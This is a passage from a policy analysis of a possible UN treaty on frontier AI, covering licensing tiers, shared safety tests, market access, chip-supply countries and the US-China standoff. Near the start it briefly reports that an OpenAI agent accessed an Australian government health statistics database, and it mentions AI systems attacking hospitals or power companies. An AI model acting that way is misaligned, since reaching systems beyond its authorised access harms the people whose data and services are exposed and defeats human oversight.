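A treaty could give members some things that neither power provides so readily, such as early warnings about dangerous models, full safety test results, and expert help when an AI system attacks a hospital or a power company. Australia's experience shows why this could be attractive. On the day of the Security Council meeting, its prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database, the Center on International Cooperation reports. Australia hosts no frontier developer, so it depends on foreign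 companies and governments to learn what such a system did and whether others might do the same.

These governments might also want a vote on which models get licences. A vote would give a country like Kenya influence it could never have through its own laws. It would also require an international authority that could overrule the US government, and the United States rejects that part of the arrangement most firmly. If national regulators issued the licences instead, the American objection would be weaker, but Kenya would again depend on an American agency. Shared test results and a right to challenge a licence might be a workable compromise, though no government has proposed one in these terms.

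General enthusiasm for AI governance does not show that governments would accept red lines or a licensing or safety tier. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's 2026 debate, up from five in 2022. Al Jazeera reported that Secretary-General António Guterres called on 23 November for a global framework within a year, backed by independent oversight. Many developing countries may welcome that call because it would give them a seat in the negotiations, but they could still disagree about bans once they saw a text.

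### More members or more coverage

A tier of testing, incident reports and technical help could plausibly bring in dozens of countries. The 24 that signed an autumn statement are the most obvious candidates, and governments already writing similar rules, such as Brazil and Nigeria, might follow. It is unknown how many of them would refuse a treaty with bans alone. Some would probably sign either version, so the regulated tier would not account for all of them.

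These 24 countries would add almost no direct coverage if both the United States and China stayed out. They have no frontier AI companies, so a rule against training a dangerous model would restrict almost nothing that happens on their territory. That also makes such a rule easy for them to accept.

Members could still affect frontier developers indirectly. The Paris Call did so by collecting signatures from governments and from companies, including the frontier developers OpenAI and Anthropic. But Google, Meta, xAI and every Chinese developer are missing from the list, and signatories can back out without breaking any law.

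A large group of members could also close their markets to unlicensed models. American companies want customers in Europe, Japan and Canada, so they might submit to tests that their own government does not require. This would work less well if a company kept its strongest model for its own research, because it would not need a license to sell that model abroad. Members could address this by making permission to sell any model depend on how the company treats all of its models. The Paris Call mentions training and internal use, so its signatories seem to have noticed this gap.

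A few countries matter because of what their companies supply. The Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML, signed both statements. If a treaty controlled chip production, the Netherlands could add more to its effect than many larger countries could. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced processors, would matter at least as much, but China would probably object to its joining any UN treaty. Neither the Dutch nor the Taiwanese government is likely to cut off American customers, since both depend on the United States for security.

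The largest gain would come from bringing in the United States or China, and each has reason to wait for the other. China's position is more compatible with a UN agreement, but it would be unlikely to limit its own companies while American ones remained unrestricted. To join, the United States would have to give up some of its lead in AI and its objection to global governance.

Greater fear of AI could change both calculations more than a better-designed second tier would. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* says governments accepted nuclear inspections, which they might otherwise have seen as expensive and intrusive, because they strongly believed in the danger of nuclear war. It also predicts that governments will want a way out of an AI agreement, because their view of the risks may change quickly. Schwab and colleagues cite research from Chatham House, a British think tank,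 suggesting that serious global coordination will become possible only after a cross-border AI crisis. The incidents of 2026 led to the September call, but two days after its release Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States still saw no reason to slow down.
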